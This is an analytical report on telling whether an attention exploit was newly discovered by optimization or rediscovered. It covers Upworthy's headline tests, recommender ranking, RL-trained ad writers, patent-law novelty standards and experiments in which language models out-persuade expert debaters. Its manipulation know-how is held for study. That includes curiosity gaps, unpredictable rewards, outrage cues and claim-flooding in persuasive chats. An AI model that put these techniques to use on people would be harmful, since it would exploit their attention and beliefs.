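# How to tell whether an exploit of human attention was newly discovered by optimization or only rediscovered

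## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Publishers, advertisers and online platforms use experiments to choose much of what people see. Software shows different versions of a headline, video or message to different people, counts who clicks or keeps watching, and keeps the versions that do better. Some of the resulting techniques hold attention very well. It is an open question whether any of them is new, or whether newspaper editors, advertisers and showmen had already discovered them all.

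Upworthy, a US publisher that started in 2012, tested competing headlines on its readers for every article. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024), a study of using language models to help pick headlines, reproduces two of the headlines from one test. The first gave away the article's point: "Hey Dude. If You Have An Older Brother, There's A Bigger Chance You're Gay." It drew 41 clicks from 4,080 showings (1.0%). The second addressed anyone who knew someone afraid of gay people and offered "A Cartoon That Will Ease Them Back To Reality" without saying what the cartoon was about. It drew 120 clicks from 4,155 showings (2.9%).

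The gap is about six standard errors wide, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the headlines differ in more than what they leave out (the winner also flatters the reader), so the test can't show why the winner did better. Matias (2024) also reported that a caching fault probably spoiled the random assignment of readers between June 2013 and January 2014, which affects 22% of Upworthy's tests. Ye and colleagues don't give a date for this test, so it may be one of them.

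Suppose the missing subject did attract readers. Upworthy's writers may have inherited the technique from print, where teasers were common long before the web. Somebody may have designed it. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) traces the "curiosity gap" headline to publishers who drew on psychological theories of curiosity. Or optimization may have found it, with thousands of tests pushing the site towards a style that nobody had in mind at the start.

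The history of this case is unusually clear. In 2011 the campaign group MoveOn took a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", a student's speech about his two mothers, and gave it a new headline, which HuffPost quotes as "Two Lesbians Raised A Baby And This Is What They Got". The video went on to get 17 million views. In The Advocate's *Zach Wahls Speech Goes Viral Again* (2011), a MoveOn staff member credited the new framing with much of the revived interest, but called this "a strong hunch". According to HuffPost, the success encouraged MoveOn's Eli Pariser to launch Upworthy. So a person wrote a headline of this kind, and guessed that it worked, before Upworthy had run any tests, and testing then made the style more common.

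### Exploits and techniques

Here, a *technique* means a cue, the human response it triggers, and the conditions under which it does so. The conditions can determine whether the cue works. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias scored Upworthy headlines from 0 to 5 for how concrete their words were, and compared headlines within 8,977 experiments. Where the headlines in a test were concrete on average (above 3.06, about half of the tests), the vaguer ones drew more clicks. Where they were vague on average (below 2.58, about 9% of tests), the more concrete ones did. The effects are small, with predicted click rates of 1.17% for a vaguer headline and 1.06% for a more concrete one in the tests with the most concrete headlines. Even so, "leave out the subject" is an incomplete description of the technique, which works when readers would otherwise learn too much from the headline but fails when they can't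 tell what they are being offered.

An *exploit of attention* is a repeatable way of getting people to look, click, stay or agree by relying on a regularity in human response rather than on the worth of what is offered. It differs from attracting people with content that they value on reflection, after they have read or watched it.

Click counts cannot distinguish an exploit of attention from an accurate signal that an article is worth reading. Upworthy's readers saw a headline, sometimes with a picture, but not the article, so the article's quality could not directly explain why one headline beat another. Still, a headline can win because it correctly tells readers that the piece is worth their time. *Urges now, interests later* helps by separating curiosity driven by urge from curiosity driven by interest. Its experiments found a present bias towards urge, with people choosing the inciting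 item now and repeatedly putting off what they find interesting. A cue that wins only when people are choosing for the present moment therefore looks more like an exploit than one they would also choose for next week, though this is a useful sign rather than a definition.

People who make such content dispute where the line falls. Upworthy described its business as sharing "stuff that matters", while many of its critics called the results clickbait. Upworthy has since said that others used the phrase "You won't believe what happens next" to mock its editorial choices. The Wahls video gives each side some support. Its headline worked by leaving something out, but many of those who clicked may have been glad to hear the speech. It is cleaner to judge the cue separately from the content behind it, because we can then ask whether the cue was new without deciding whether Upworthy did its readers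 a service.

### Optimization: variation plus selection

*Optimization* here means automated search that produces or receives candidates, measures how people respond to them (or uses a model to predict how they will), and keeps those that score higher. Its two parts, variation and selection, can be controlled by different parties. The *candidate source* is whatever supplies the candidates, such as an editor, a video creator, or a language model. The source matters in any argument about novelty because selection can only keep candidates that were supplied. Four forms of search matter most.

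The simplest is the A/B test, in which software shows two or more versions to people at random and compares the results. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest public record, with 32,487 of Upworthy's tests. Upworthy automated only the random assignment and the counting, and its writers and editors supplied every version. *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (Nieman Lab, 2023) quotes a company slide deck that told staff to write 25 headlines for each story, on the theory that desperation would help them think of ideas. Editors picked a few to test, watched the clicks, stopped when they felt they had seen enough, and chose the winner, which was not always the version with the most clicks. If the results disappointed them, they rewrote the headlines and tested again.

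A test of this kind can teach writers something new about headlines they have already written, but it doesn't produce new ones. Ye and colleagues showed people pairs of Upworthy headlines whose click rates differed significantly and asked which was catchier; the answers were not significantly better than guesses. This is evidence that selection adds knowledge, but only of *how well* a technique works, because people had written both headlines in every pair. Nieman Lab makes a similar point about a study of some 105,000 Upworthy headlines, in which each additional negative word raised the click rate of an average headline by 2.3% in relative terms. The study measured an effect that newsrooms had long suspected and revealed no "previously unknown secret sauce".

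A bandit, named after the slot machine, does the same job as an A/B test but wastes less traffic on bad versions, because it shifts traffic towards the leader as results arrive instead of splitting it equally until the test ends. One common rule, the Upper Confidence Bound, scores each headline by its click rate so far plus a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as the headline is shown more often. The next reader gets the headline with the highest score, so a promising but little-tried headline can still be chosen. Ye and colleagues started such a bandit off with a language model's predictions and ran it on Upworthy's data, where it chose among headlines the site's editors had written. It beat the site's own procedure by 8–9% when traffic was scarce and by 4–5% when there was more.

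With a recommender, the pool of candidates becomes enormous. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the core of almost every social media feed as a ranking by predicted engagement, meaning the user's moment-to-moment actions, such as likes, comments or minutes watched. The system predicts these from how similar users behaved towards similar posts. Facebook's 2018 formula, as the essay reconstructs it, added up the predicted probabilities of each kind of interaction, with weights that engineers set by hand, and then adjusted the sum for how close the user was to the poster. The company cares more about other things, such as whether people come back, but it uses engagement as a proxy because the system can measure it after every post. Engineers call the first step "candidate generation", which is a little misleading because the step only narrows the pool to a few hundred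 existing items. The candidates come from the users and creators who post, and creators adapt what they make to what the ranking rewards.

Very little human insight about what hooks people goes into the ranking itself. Michel and Gandon add in *Pay Attention* that a recommender picks up features of content that happen to exploit a psychological bias, rather than discovering the bias itself. These features stay implicit in the model unless somebody studies its recommendations afterwards. A platform could thus be using a technique that none of its engineers could describe, whether or not anybody else had ever described it.

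Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the generator. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the procedure for a language model that writes advertisements. Pairs of ads with known performance first train a reward model, which assigns a score $r$ to each text. The scores relate to performance through the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that text $y_1$ outperforms text $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

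$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

The language model then writes ads, and training adjusts it to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \alpha\,\text{length}(y) \,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is the ad. The KL term penalizes the new model $\pi$ according to how far it has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model it started as. The last term counters the model's tendency to write longer and longer ads.

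In this form the language model is the candidate source, and selection reshapes it, so in principle it could come to write things that no copywriter would have submitted. Two details of the Facebook system make this less likely. The KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, which for a language model is largely human writing. The reward model also picked the better of two unseen ads only about 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so selection by real human response was weak. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) optimizes the generated ad's click rate minus that of the ad a person wrote for the same product. This objective seems closer to measuring novelty, but a model can also beat the merchant's ad by using a familiar technique more skilfully, or just more consistently.

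### Three criteria, and two senses of "new"

Claims that optimization has discovered an exploit tend to rest on three criteria.

- **No precedent:** nobody used the same technique before the optimization in question.
- **Appearance only under optimization:** the technique turns up where a search against human response is running, and does not turn up where the same sources produce material without one.
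- **No designer's intent:** nobody conceived the technique and set out to build it.

None of these is enough alone. An unprecedented technique may have been designed. Infinite scrolling has no obvious counterpart in print, and Michel and Gandon list it among the techniques that people engineered on purpose to use cognitive biases. (They also list the pull-to-refresh gesture, which they liken to a slot machine, and that comparison already puts its lack of precedent in doubt.)

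A technique that nobody designed may still be ancient. The Knight essay argues that online ads with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus are almost certainly a product of click-rate optimization, not of anybody's wish to disgust the public. So few people click on any ad that a revolting picture succeeds if it tempts about one viewer in a thousand, and the system doesn't count the viewers who recoil. Even if nobody planned these ads, morbid curiosity is much older than advertising software.

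An exploit's appearing only under optimization is also weak evidence that optimization discovered it, because testing changes what people do. An Upworthy writer working on the twenty-fifth headline of the afternoon because of the testing system might never have written that line otherwise, but a person still thought of it. Measurement can also reveal a habit that people already had. Poynter reported on some 10,000 tests at more than 100 publishers, in which headlines with "this", "that" or "these" drew substantially more clicks than the norm. MoveOn's headline about the Wahls family also used "this", and its writer was relying on a hunch.

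The word "new" also has two senses. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person or program that came up with it, even if others had it before. She calls it H-creative (H for historical) if no one in history had it before. Her examples of programs that are creative only in the P sense include some that worked out scientific generalizations people had found centuries earlier. She also mentions an H-creative program, whose design for a three-dimensional silicon chip was patented.

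In this report, novelty always means novelty in the H sense, judged against the *human repertoire*. The repertoire is every technique that people have used or known, whether they wrote it down or only practised it. A *precedent* is an earlier use of the same technique by people. It is *rediscovery* when optimization reaches a technique already in the repertoire, even if it does so independently. With language models, even novelty in the P sense is doubtful, because a model trained on a century of advertising copy may only be repeating it.

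Novelty in the H sense is hard to establish because a single precedent refutes the claim and even a long search can't quite prove it. Proof is especially difficult for a craft whose practitioners often worked by feel and kept no records. Boden faces the same difficulty when she counts Shakespeare's image of sleep as a knitter mending a torn sleeve as historically new, since she assumes that he didn't take it from Petrarch or some other earlier writer.

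## When two techniques count as the same

A single precedent refutes a claim of novelty, but what counts as a precedent depends on how one describes the technique. Any technique has a precedent if it is described broadly enough and lacks one if it is described in enough detail.

Upworthy's headline about the cartoon, which kept the cartoon's subject back, shows how easily the verdict changes.

Described most broadly, the headline arouses curiosity. Serial novelists did that by breaking off at a tense moment, and fairground showmen did it by talking up whatever was behind the curtain. On this description, Upworthy's tests discovered nothing new, and no test of headlines could, because any headline that worked through curiosity would have the same precedents.

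The headline's exact wording is almost certainly new, but so is the wording of the headline it beat and of most headlines on any day's front page. New wording is therefore not evidence that a headline exploits attention in a new way.

A description between these extremes might be that the headline points to a particular item, promises what the item will do, and withholds what is in it, so readers click to find out. This works when a fuller headline would have told them too much. Only at this level of description can a search of the record change anyone's mind about whether the technique is new, because the answer depends on what people did earlier. MoveOn's "This Is What They Got" came before Upworthy, so the technique has a precedent. If nobody had written such a headline before Upworthy began testing, the technique would have been new under the same description.

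### A standard in the middle

The definition of a technique suggests that two techniques are the same when they share the cue, the human response and the conditions under which the cue produces that response. But a description of a cue or condition can also be broad or narrow, so this standard still needs a rule for which details to include. A reasonable rule is to include a detail only if changing it changes how people respond.

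Replacing the cartoon with a short video would probably make little difference to Upworthy's readers, so the description of the technique can omit "cartoon". It has to include how much the competing headlines reveal, because Aubin Le Quéré and Matias found that vagueness can help or hurt depending on this. "Arouse curiosity" is too broad because it omits that condition. Most of the exact wording could change without consequence, so using it as the description would be too narrow.

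Under this rule, people who disagree about whether two techniques are the same can run an experiment. They can put the older cue in the newer setting and see whether it gets the same response as the newer cue.

Michel and Gandon liken the pull-to-refresh gesture to a slot machine. In both cases a person pulls, waits, sometimes gets a reward, and pulls again. But a gambler pays for each pull, has to go to the machine, and plays for money, while a phone user carries the device, pulls for free, and is rewarded with posts. Whether these differences matter depends on how people respond to them, which we can't learn by comparing descriptions. If payment and money prizes hardly affect how compulsively people pull, the gesture has a precedent. The claim of precedent is much weaker if free pulling for social rewards hooks people who would never get hooked on a slot machine.

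The standard has weaknesses. Urge and interest can produce the same clicks, so two different responses may look the same. Nobody can run experiments on the newspaper readers of 1890, either. Many verdicts will therefore rest on judgement about which details would have mattered.

### What patent law can lend

Patent examiners decide every day whether an invention is the same as something older. Under *Chapter 2100 Patentability*, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, an examiner first establishes what the applicant has invented and what the claims cover, and only then searches earlier work. A claim is the sentence that defines what the applicant wants to own. Examiners read it as broadly as its wording reasonably allows, so more earlier work can match a broader claim.

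This order of work is worth borrowing for arguments about attention. Writing down the cue, response and conditions before anyone searches the record prevents people from changing the description to suit their case. Otherwise, someone who claims that a machine has found a new way to manipulate people can answer a precedent by pointing to differences in detail, and a sceptic can broaden the description until something ancient fits.

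In patent law, an invention isn't new if earlier work "anticipates" it. USPTO's *2131 Anticipation* quotes a 1987 ruling that a single earlier reference must contain every element of the claim, either openly or inherently. According to the version of the manual that the patent firm BlueIron republishes, the elements must also be arranged as the claim requires, though the terminology may differ. By this standard, a sceptic can't cite a teaser in one newspaper and flattery in another as precedent for a headline that combines the two.

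The rules for broad and narrow claims explain why the verdict on the cartoon headline flipped. *Trilateral Project 24.1-Biotechnology*, a comparison of patent practice on the Japan Patent Office's website, states that an earlier specific case always defeats a later claim to the whole category, but a large earlier category does not defeat a later claim to one specific member. A small category may. In 1962 a US court treated a category of 20 chemicals as describing each of them, because a skilled reader would picture them all. An old handbook's advice to arouse curiosity is a very large category, so it is no precedent for any particular way of doing so. However, one old headline that withheld its subject is enough to defeat a claim to have discovered curiosity headlines in general.

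Patent law also separates a practice from its explanation. USPTO's *Combined 102 and 103 Workshop* (2018) gives the example of a claim to an amount of the drug indomethacin sufficient to inhibit the synthesis of prostaglandins. An earlier document described using the drug against inflammation, without giving this mechanism. The examiner could reject the claim because the old use already involved that amount. A separate document established the mechanism, and it did not have to predate the claim. A 1999 ruling quoted in *2112 Requirements of Rejection Based on Inherency; Burden of Proof* states the general principle that finding the scientific explanation for an old thing does not make the thing new. This principle suits a craft whose practitioners often couldn't say why their methods worked. If editors were already withholding the subject where a plain headline would have given too much away,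 a later study of concreteness adds knowledge about an old technique.

An applicant can easily avoid anticipation by changing one element of the claim, which is why Klarquist's *Anticipation (Sec. 102)*, a law firm's digest of rulings, includes a judge's remark that novelty cases are "quite rare". Most of the filtering comes from a further requirement, that the invention must not be obvious. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex, Inc.* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that combining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious when the results are predictable. According to FindLaw's summary, the Court also warned that showing each element to be old does not by itself prove the combination obvious.

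Suppose a language model writes a message that combines three old techniques: flattery, a withheld subject and a deadline. An experiment could test all eight versions of the message, with each technique either included or left out. If the full message does about as well as expected from the techniques' separate effects, there is no extra effect to explain. If it does far better, the combination may be a technique in its own right.

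Unpredictable success isn't enough to make a technique new, though. If it were, ordinary copywriting would be full of new techniques, since the people Ye and colleagues tested could not reliably pick Upworthy's winning headlines.

Other parts of patent law transfer badly. An examiner can compare patent claims on paper because their elements are mostly physical parts or steps, but a technique for exploiting attention is defined partly by the human response to it, which someone has to measure. Prior art consists of what was available to the public, such as through publication, use or sale, while the human repertoire includes tricks that swindlers taught only to each other, which are hard to find in the historical record. Finally, an applicant gets a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse. Because so much of the craft of persuasion is unrecorded, a claim that an exploit is new should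 not get the same benefit of the doubt when a search finds no precedent.

### Koza's measure of machine invention

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, worked on a question closer to this report's in genetic programming, where computers evolve programs and designs by varying them and keeping the ones that perform better. Published demonstrations of such methods often solved toy problems, so he drew up criteria for results that deserved to be taken seriously. *Definition of "Human-Competitive"* lists eight, and a result has to meet only one.

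Boing Boing's *turing test for gene* (2003) reprinted some of these criteria. A result qualifies if it was patented in the past, improves on a patented invention or would be patentable today. It also qualifies if it matches or improves on a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new, or if it is publishable as new science in its own right, regardless of its mechanical origin.

This scheme is useful because outside bodies with no stake in the machine's reputation judge the result separately from the process that produced it. Attention researchers have no equivalent of the patent office, but they could at least ask experienced copywriters to judge a technique without telling them that software produced it.

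Koza's scheme fails as a test of novelty because a machine can pass by reinventing something, though he didn't design it for that purpose. According to MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001), the Stanford group judged its success by whether it could duplicate or infringe existing patents. *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming* includes 21 cases that matched earlier patented inventions and 2 that were patentable new ones. On these figures, a machine can compete with human inventors while mainly rediscovering earlier inventions.

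Koza later reported that most of the results that duplicated a patented invention's function were novel designs that did not infringe the patent. The equivalent for attention would be a cue nobody had used before that triggers a familiar response, such as a new kind of picture that appeals to morbid curiosity.

This case exposes a gap in the middle standard. The rule about dropping details that make no difference would treat a joke and a threat as the same cue if they got the same clicks from the same readers. The comparison therefore has to include conditions in which a technique stops working. A joke may fail when people see it again, for example, while a threat may keep working. Two cues count as the same only if they can replace each other under all the conditions compared. If a new cue counts as different but relies on a familiar response, it is more accurate to call it a new way to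 trigger that response than a newly discovered human weakness.

### Differences of degree

A machine might also use a familiar cue in the familiar way, but far more of it than a person could. The best evidence on this comes from persuasion. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

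In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were chatting with. A comparison group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table gives shifts in agreement relative to that group, in percentage points, pooled across the three experiments.

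| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a lay tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policy stances, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the individual persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

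The researchers told the models to rely on information because earlier research had identified this as the best approach, so the AI had not found the strategy itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that people had written from theories of persuasion, in experiments with 76,977 participants. A prompt to supply facts and evidence moved participants by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Prompts to reframe the issue in moral terms, or to use a method known as deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction.

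In the second experiment of the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to narrow the gap between the debaters and the AI in two ways. First, they coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have said at any point. After the coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

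Then the researchers slowed the AI down. Left alone, it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. The constrained version waited about 92 seconds before each reply and had a target of 51 words. The models obeyed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day to

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

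where $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far and $p_t$ is the share of the sample already collected. If a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, its next target would be 41. The method matches average length and leaves individual messages free to vary; the final average was 55 words.

At human length and speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

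### Giving the machine human limits

The same procedure could test other claims of superhuman influence. A researcher would identify what the machine has more of than any person, such as speed, length, attempts or information about the audience, then limit it to a human amount and measure how much of the machine's advantage remains. If the advantage disappears, it depended on the extra quantity. Any advantage that remains has another source, possibly a technique outside the human repertoire.

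A new technique would be only one possible explanation for a machine keeping its lead, because the machine could also be more skilled with old techniques or know more facts than its opponent. Even an AI that had been slowed down could draw on everything it had learned in training.

A lead that disappears can also have more than one explanation. A technique that takes 300 words to set up can't fit in a 51-word message, so the limit might suppress a new technique along with the extra speed. The researchers also changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

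Uncoached debaters are a better benchmark for novelty than coached ones, since nobody had shown them how the AI argued. By the within-experiment estimates, the slowed AI trailed the full-speed AI by 4.2 points, coached debaters trailed it by 4.1, and uncoached debaters by 6.0. The slowed AI may therefore have kept a small lead over the uncoached debaters. This is only a hint, because it compares results from different experiments and the effect of coaching was itself uncertain.

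The chat window also caused some of the "human" limit. The researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared paragraphs could send 300 words almost at once.

### Is speed a technique?

One can argue from these results that speed beyond human reach is itself a new technique. No person can read an objection and answer it a second later with 294 relevant words. A leaflet delivers that much text at once, but it can't reply. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with the model GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, so being able to reply seems to matter a lot. On this view, the AI works under conditions that no earlier persuader could create, and the middle standard counts those conditions as part of the technique.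 Patent law offers some support, since the USPTO's *716.02 Allegations of Unexpected Results* cites a 1974 case in which a court treated a large enough improvement as a difference in kind.

The opposing argument is that the AI does an old thing faster. Debaters already train to produce many facts quickly, and the researchers instructed the AI to do the same. Patent law also supports this argument, and more directly. BlueIron's *How does automating a manual activity affect patentability?* (2024) quotes the examiners' manual, under which replacing manual work with a machine that achieves the same result is not enough to set an invention apart. A 2023 ruling reproduced in BlueIron's *§716.02 Allegations of Unexpected Results* gives less weight to a predictable result of unexpected size than to a new property unlike the known one.

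That ruling suggests a sensible way to decide. Still pictures shown one after another look like still pictures until they change fast enough for viewers to see movement. Because the extra speed then produces a different response, we have good reason to call the result something new. We can judge the AI's flood of claims the same way, by checking whether listeners respond to it differently or just respond more.

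Most of the evidence suggests that they respond more. The constraint cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between AI and people. Slowing the AI also lowered its ratings most for strong arguments and for teaching the listener something. Its ratings for understanding and enjoyment fell by about half as much.

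The evidence is limited because the researchers studied only 13 groups and did not randomly assign the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. They also can't say why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that suits a particular listener, or listeners may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion.

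Alternatively, the AI's rapid messages may have left listeners too little time to think of counterarguments. That would differ from weighing the facts, and it might justify calling the technique new. Attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if this explanation were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human one. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Both effects had mostly faded, but at least as large a share of the AI's remained. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that the AI left people too little time to think of counterarguments.

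On balance, the lead over debaters seems to come from unusually heavy use of an old technique. It could still be harmful, since a machine can outdo people without doing anything new. We also can't infer much from it about what optimization might find, because the 2026 experiments used general-purpose models with a fixed strategy.

The 2025 experiments included a relevant search, in which Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a listener's mind most, and sent that reply. For openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and the number of claims by 1.15. Elsewhere in the study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, so the added claims would account for only about a third of a point. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from comparing different prompts. Still, the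 added claims don't seem to explain the whole increase, and the rest may come from better-chosen facts or familiar skills.

No one has applied the human-limits test to the most lopsided result of 2026 either. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the comparison group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The researchers again supplied a strategy from earlier research, which was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but they did not slow the AI down. Earlier work had also found that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to act, so we can't assume that the AI's lead would vanish at human speed. At a follow-up about four and a half months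 later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

All of this concerns persuasion in text. The participants were paid volunteers, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may watch a video for a second or two. A recommender writes no messages to shorten, so a fair test might instead let it choose only among as many videos as an editor could watch, using only what a shopkeeper might remember about a regular customer. If it then held viewers no better than a good editor did, its usual advantage would lie in scale. We can't predict the result of that experiment from the debaters' results.

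## First criterion: no precedent among human persuaders

One precedent is enough to refute a claim of novelty, so novelty is easier to refute than to establish. But much writing about online platforms offers only an analogy, such as comparing the pull-to-refresh gesture to a slot machine. An analogy takes less work than a proper search for precedents, but it does not show when an exploit was first used or that people responded in the same way.

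### How to search

The searcher first writes down the technique's cue, response and conditions, leaving out details that don't change how people respond. They also set a cut-off date, which for Upworthy's headlines would be 2012, when the site began. For a language model, they set two dates, the start of optimization and the end of the training data, because any human example from before the second date might have been in the data.

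The next step is to list the trades that would have known the technique because their members made a living from the same response. Newspaper sellers and advertisers needed people to look, theatres and fairgrounds needed them to pay before they had seen the show, and fundraisers, preachers and swindlers needed them to agree to something. Their records are uneven. Advertisers wrote manuals and preachers published sermons, but much of what we know about fraud comes from the trials of people who got caught.

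Searchers also need the vocabulary of the time. Searching a 1920s advertising manual for "clickbait" would find nothing, though its author might discuss something very similar as a "blind headline". Grammar can help where names have changed. *You Won't Believe What's in this Paper!*, a linguistic study of clickbait headlines, examines how particular parts of speech help create a gap in the reader's knowledge. A searcher could look for the same features in digitized newspapers.

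Finally, judges who don't know the purpose of the search read the proposed precedents with the dates removed and mark which elements of the technique each one contains. The searcher mixes in modern examples of the technique, which the judges should recognize, and randomly chosen old advertisements or sermons, which they should mostly reject. If the judges accept 60% of the proposed precedents but also 50% of the random items, the description of the technique is too loose to be useful. The judges also need evidence of how people responded at the time, such as sales figures, because the wording alone can't show that.

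No such panel seems to have rated any of the four techniques discussed next, so the verdicts on them are provisional.

### The curiosity-gap headline

The psychology behind these headlines is older than the web. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in what they know. He wanted to explain why curiosity is intense and short-lived, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why satisfying it often disappoints. His description also fits the experience of clicking on a bad headline. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) trace the idea of a gap in knowledge back to William James in 1890. This work shows that people understood the response, but not that anyone had used such headlines to provoke it.

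Serial fiction used the same curiosity earlier; Dickens began publishing *The Pickwick Papers* in monthly parts in 1836. But a serial's readers have already spent hours with the characters, while a headline has about a second to work on a stranger. Because the conditions differ so much, the serial is related to the curiosity-gap headline but is not a precedent for it.

Advertising offers a much closer match. In *Scientific Advertising* (1923), the American copywriter Claude Hopkins warned against "blind" headlines, which don't reveal what an advertisement is about. He conceded that such a headline might attract many times as many readers, but objected that most of the extra readers would never buy the product, while people who might have bought it wouldn't realize that the advertisement was for them. John Caples's mid-1920s mail-order advertisement for a music correspondence course is an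 even closer match. Its headline begins "They Laughed When I Sat Down at the Piano" and stops just before the reader learns what happened when the narrator played. It points to a particular event, hints at a surprise and withholds the details.

So advertisers knew the technique, or something very close to it, almost ninety years before Upworthy. Hopkins's objection may also explain why the technique later became so common. He judged a headline by what it cost to win a customer, so attracting idle readers was a waste of money. A website that sells advertising by the page view gets paid for those readers. On this account, the web made an already known technique profitable by changing what counted as success.

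Newspapers had not always written headlines this way. Visual Thesaurus reproduces the start of an 1899 *Chicago Tribune* story, which it calls typical of print at the time. The largest headline gave the essential facts and each smaller one added detail, so readers could stop once their curiosity was satisfied. This is close to the opposite of an Upworthy headline. The best precedents come from mail-order sellers, and a search limited to news pages could easily have missed them.

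### Waiting items, unpredictable rewards and outrage

Many apps send messages saying that something personal is waiting for the user, such as a photograph they appear in or a summary of their year. Hopkins describes a man who did this by letter. Many advertisers mailed out small gifts, such as memorandum books, and got very little in return. This man instead wrote that he had a leather-covered book with the recipient's name on it, which he would send on request. The request form also asked for information that showed what the recipient might buy. Nearly all the men filled it in, and Hopkins concluded that people will make an effort to get something with their name on it "even though the thing is a trifle".

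This is a very good match, including the collection of personal data. The main difference is repetition. Each letter cost money and committed the sender to giving away a book, whereas an app can send a notification every day for almost nothing. BJ Fogg, the Stanford psychologist who in 1997 proposed the study of computers as persuasive technologies, saw this as a particular danger. *The Great Distractor* (Bridle, 2021), a history of attention-holding media, quotes his warning that computers can be "proactively persistent". The 1923 letter is a precedent for the whole technique if daily repetition only makes people ignore the message, but for only part of it if repetition builds a habit that no single letter could.

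Unpredictable reward means that an action is rewarded only some of the time, and people can't tell when. The standard scientific source is *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), by Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner. In what they called a variable-ratio schedule, an animal gets food after a number of responses that varies around an average. Pigeons on such a schedule peck quickly and steadily, and they keep going for a long time after the food stops. The book dates the scientific knowledge, but commercial use on people is older, since slot machines were already taking coins in the 1890s.

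Casinos today are a less reliable precedent than those early machines. According to Bridle, Fogg worried that casinos would use research on persuasive computers to make their slot machines more seductive. If any of them did, a modern casino may resemble an app because it borrowed from computer designers. The searcher therefore needs examples from before the two industries could learn from each other. Tristan Harris, a former student of Fogg's who later worked at Google, called the big technology companies' products "attention casinos" in a 2013 presentation. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't show which industry had the technique first.

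The case of outrage at an opposing group is less clear. Michel and Gandon give the example of a sports club supporter who gets angry and reacts when the recommender picks the right sport, an article about a rival club and a mocking tone. Political writers were trying to provoke such anger two centuries ago. American newspapers of the 1790s openly supported one party or the other, and in 1800 the pamphleteer James Callender went to prison for *The Prospect Before Us*, his attack on President John Adams.

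Callender's pamphlet is evidence that a human persuader used the cue, but it doesn't show how many people bought it because it made them angry. An attack on a president also differs from mockery of the ordinary people who support him. It is also unclear whether negative emotion produces more engagement overall on social media. Michel and Gandon report that anger spreads faster there than other emotions, but that in some cases people shared positive material more. A precedent for the general technique almost certainly exists, but nobody can show that people responded to it in the same way until the modern response is better established.

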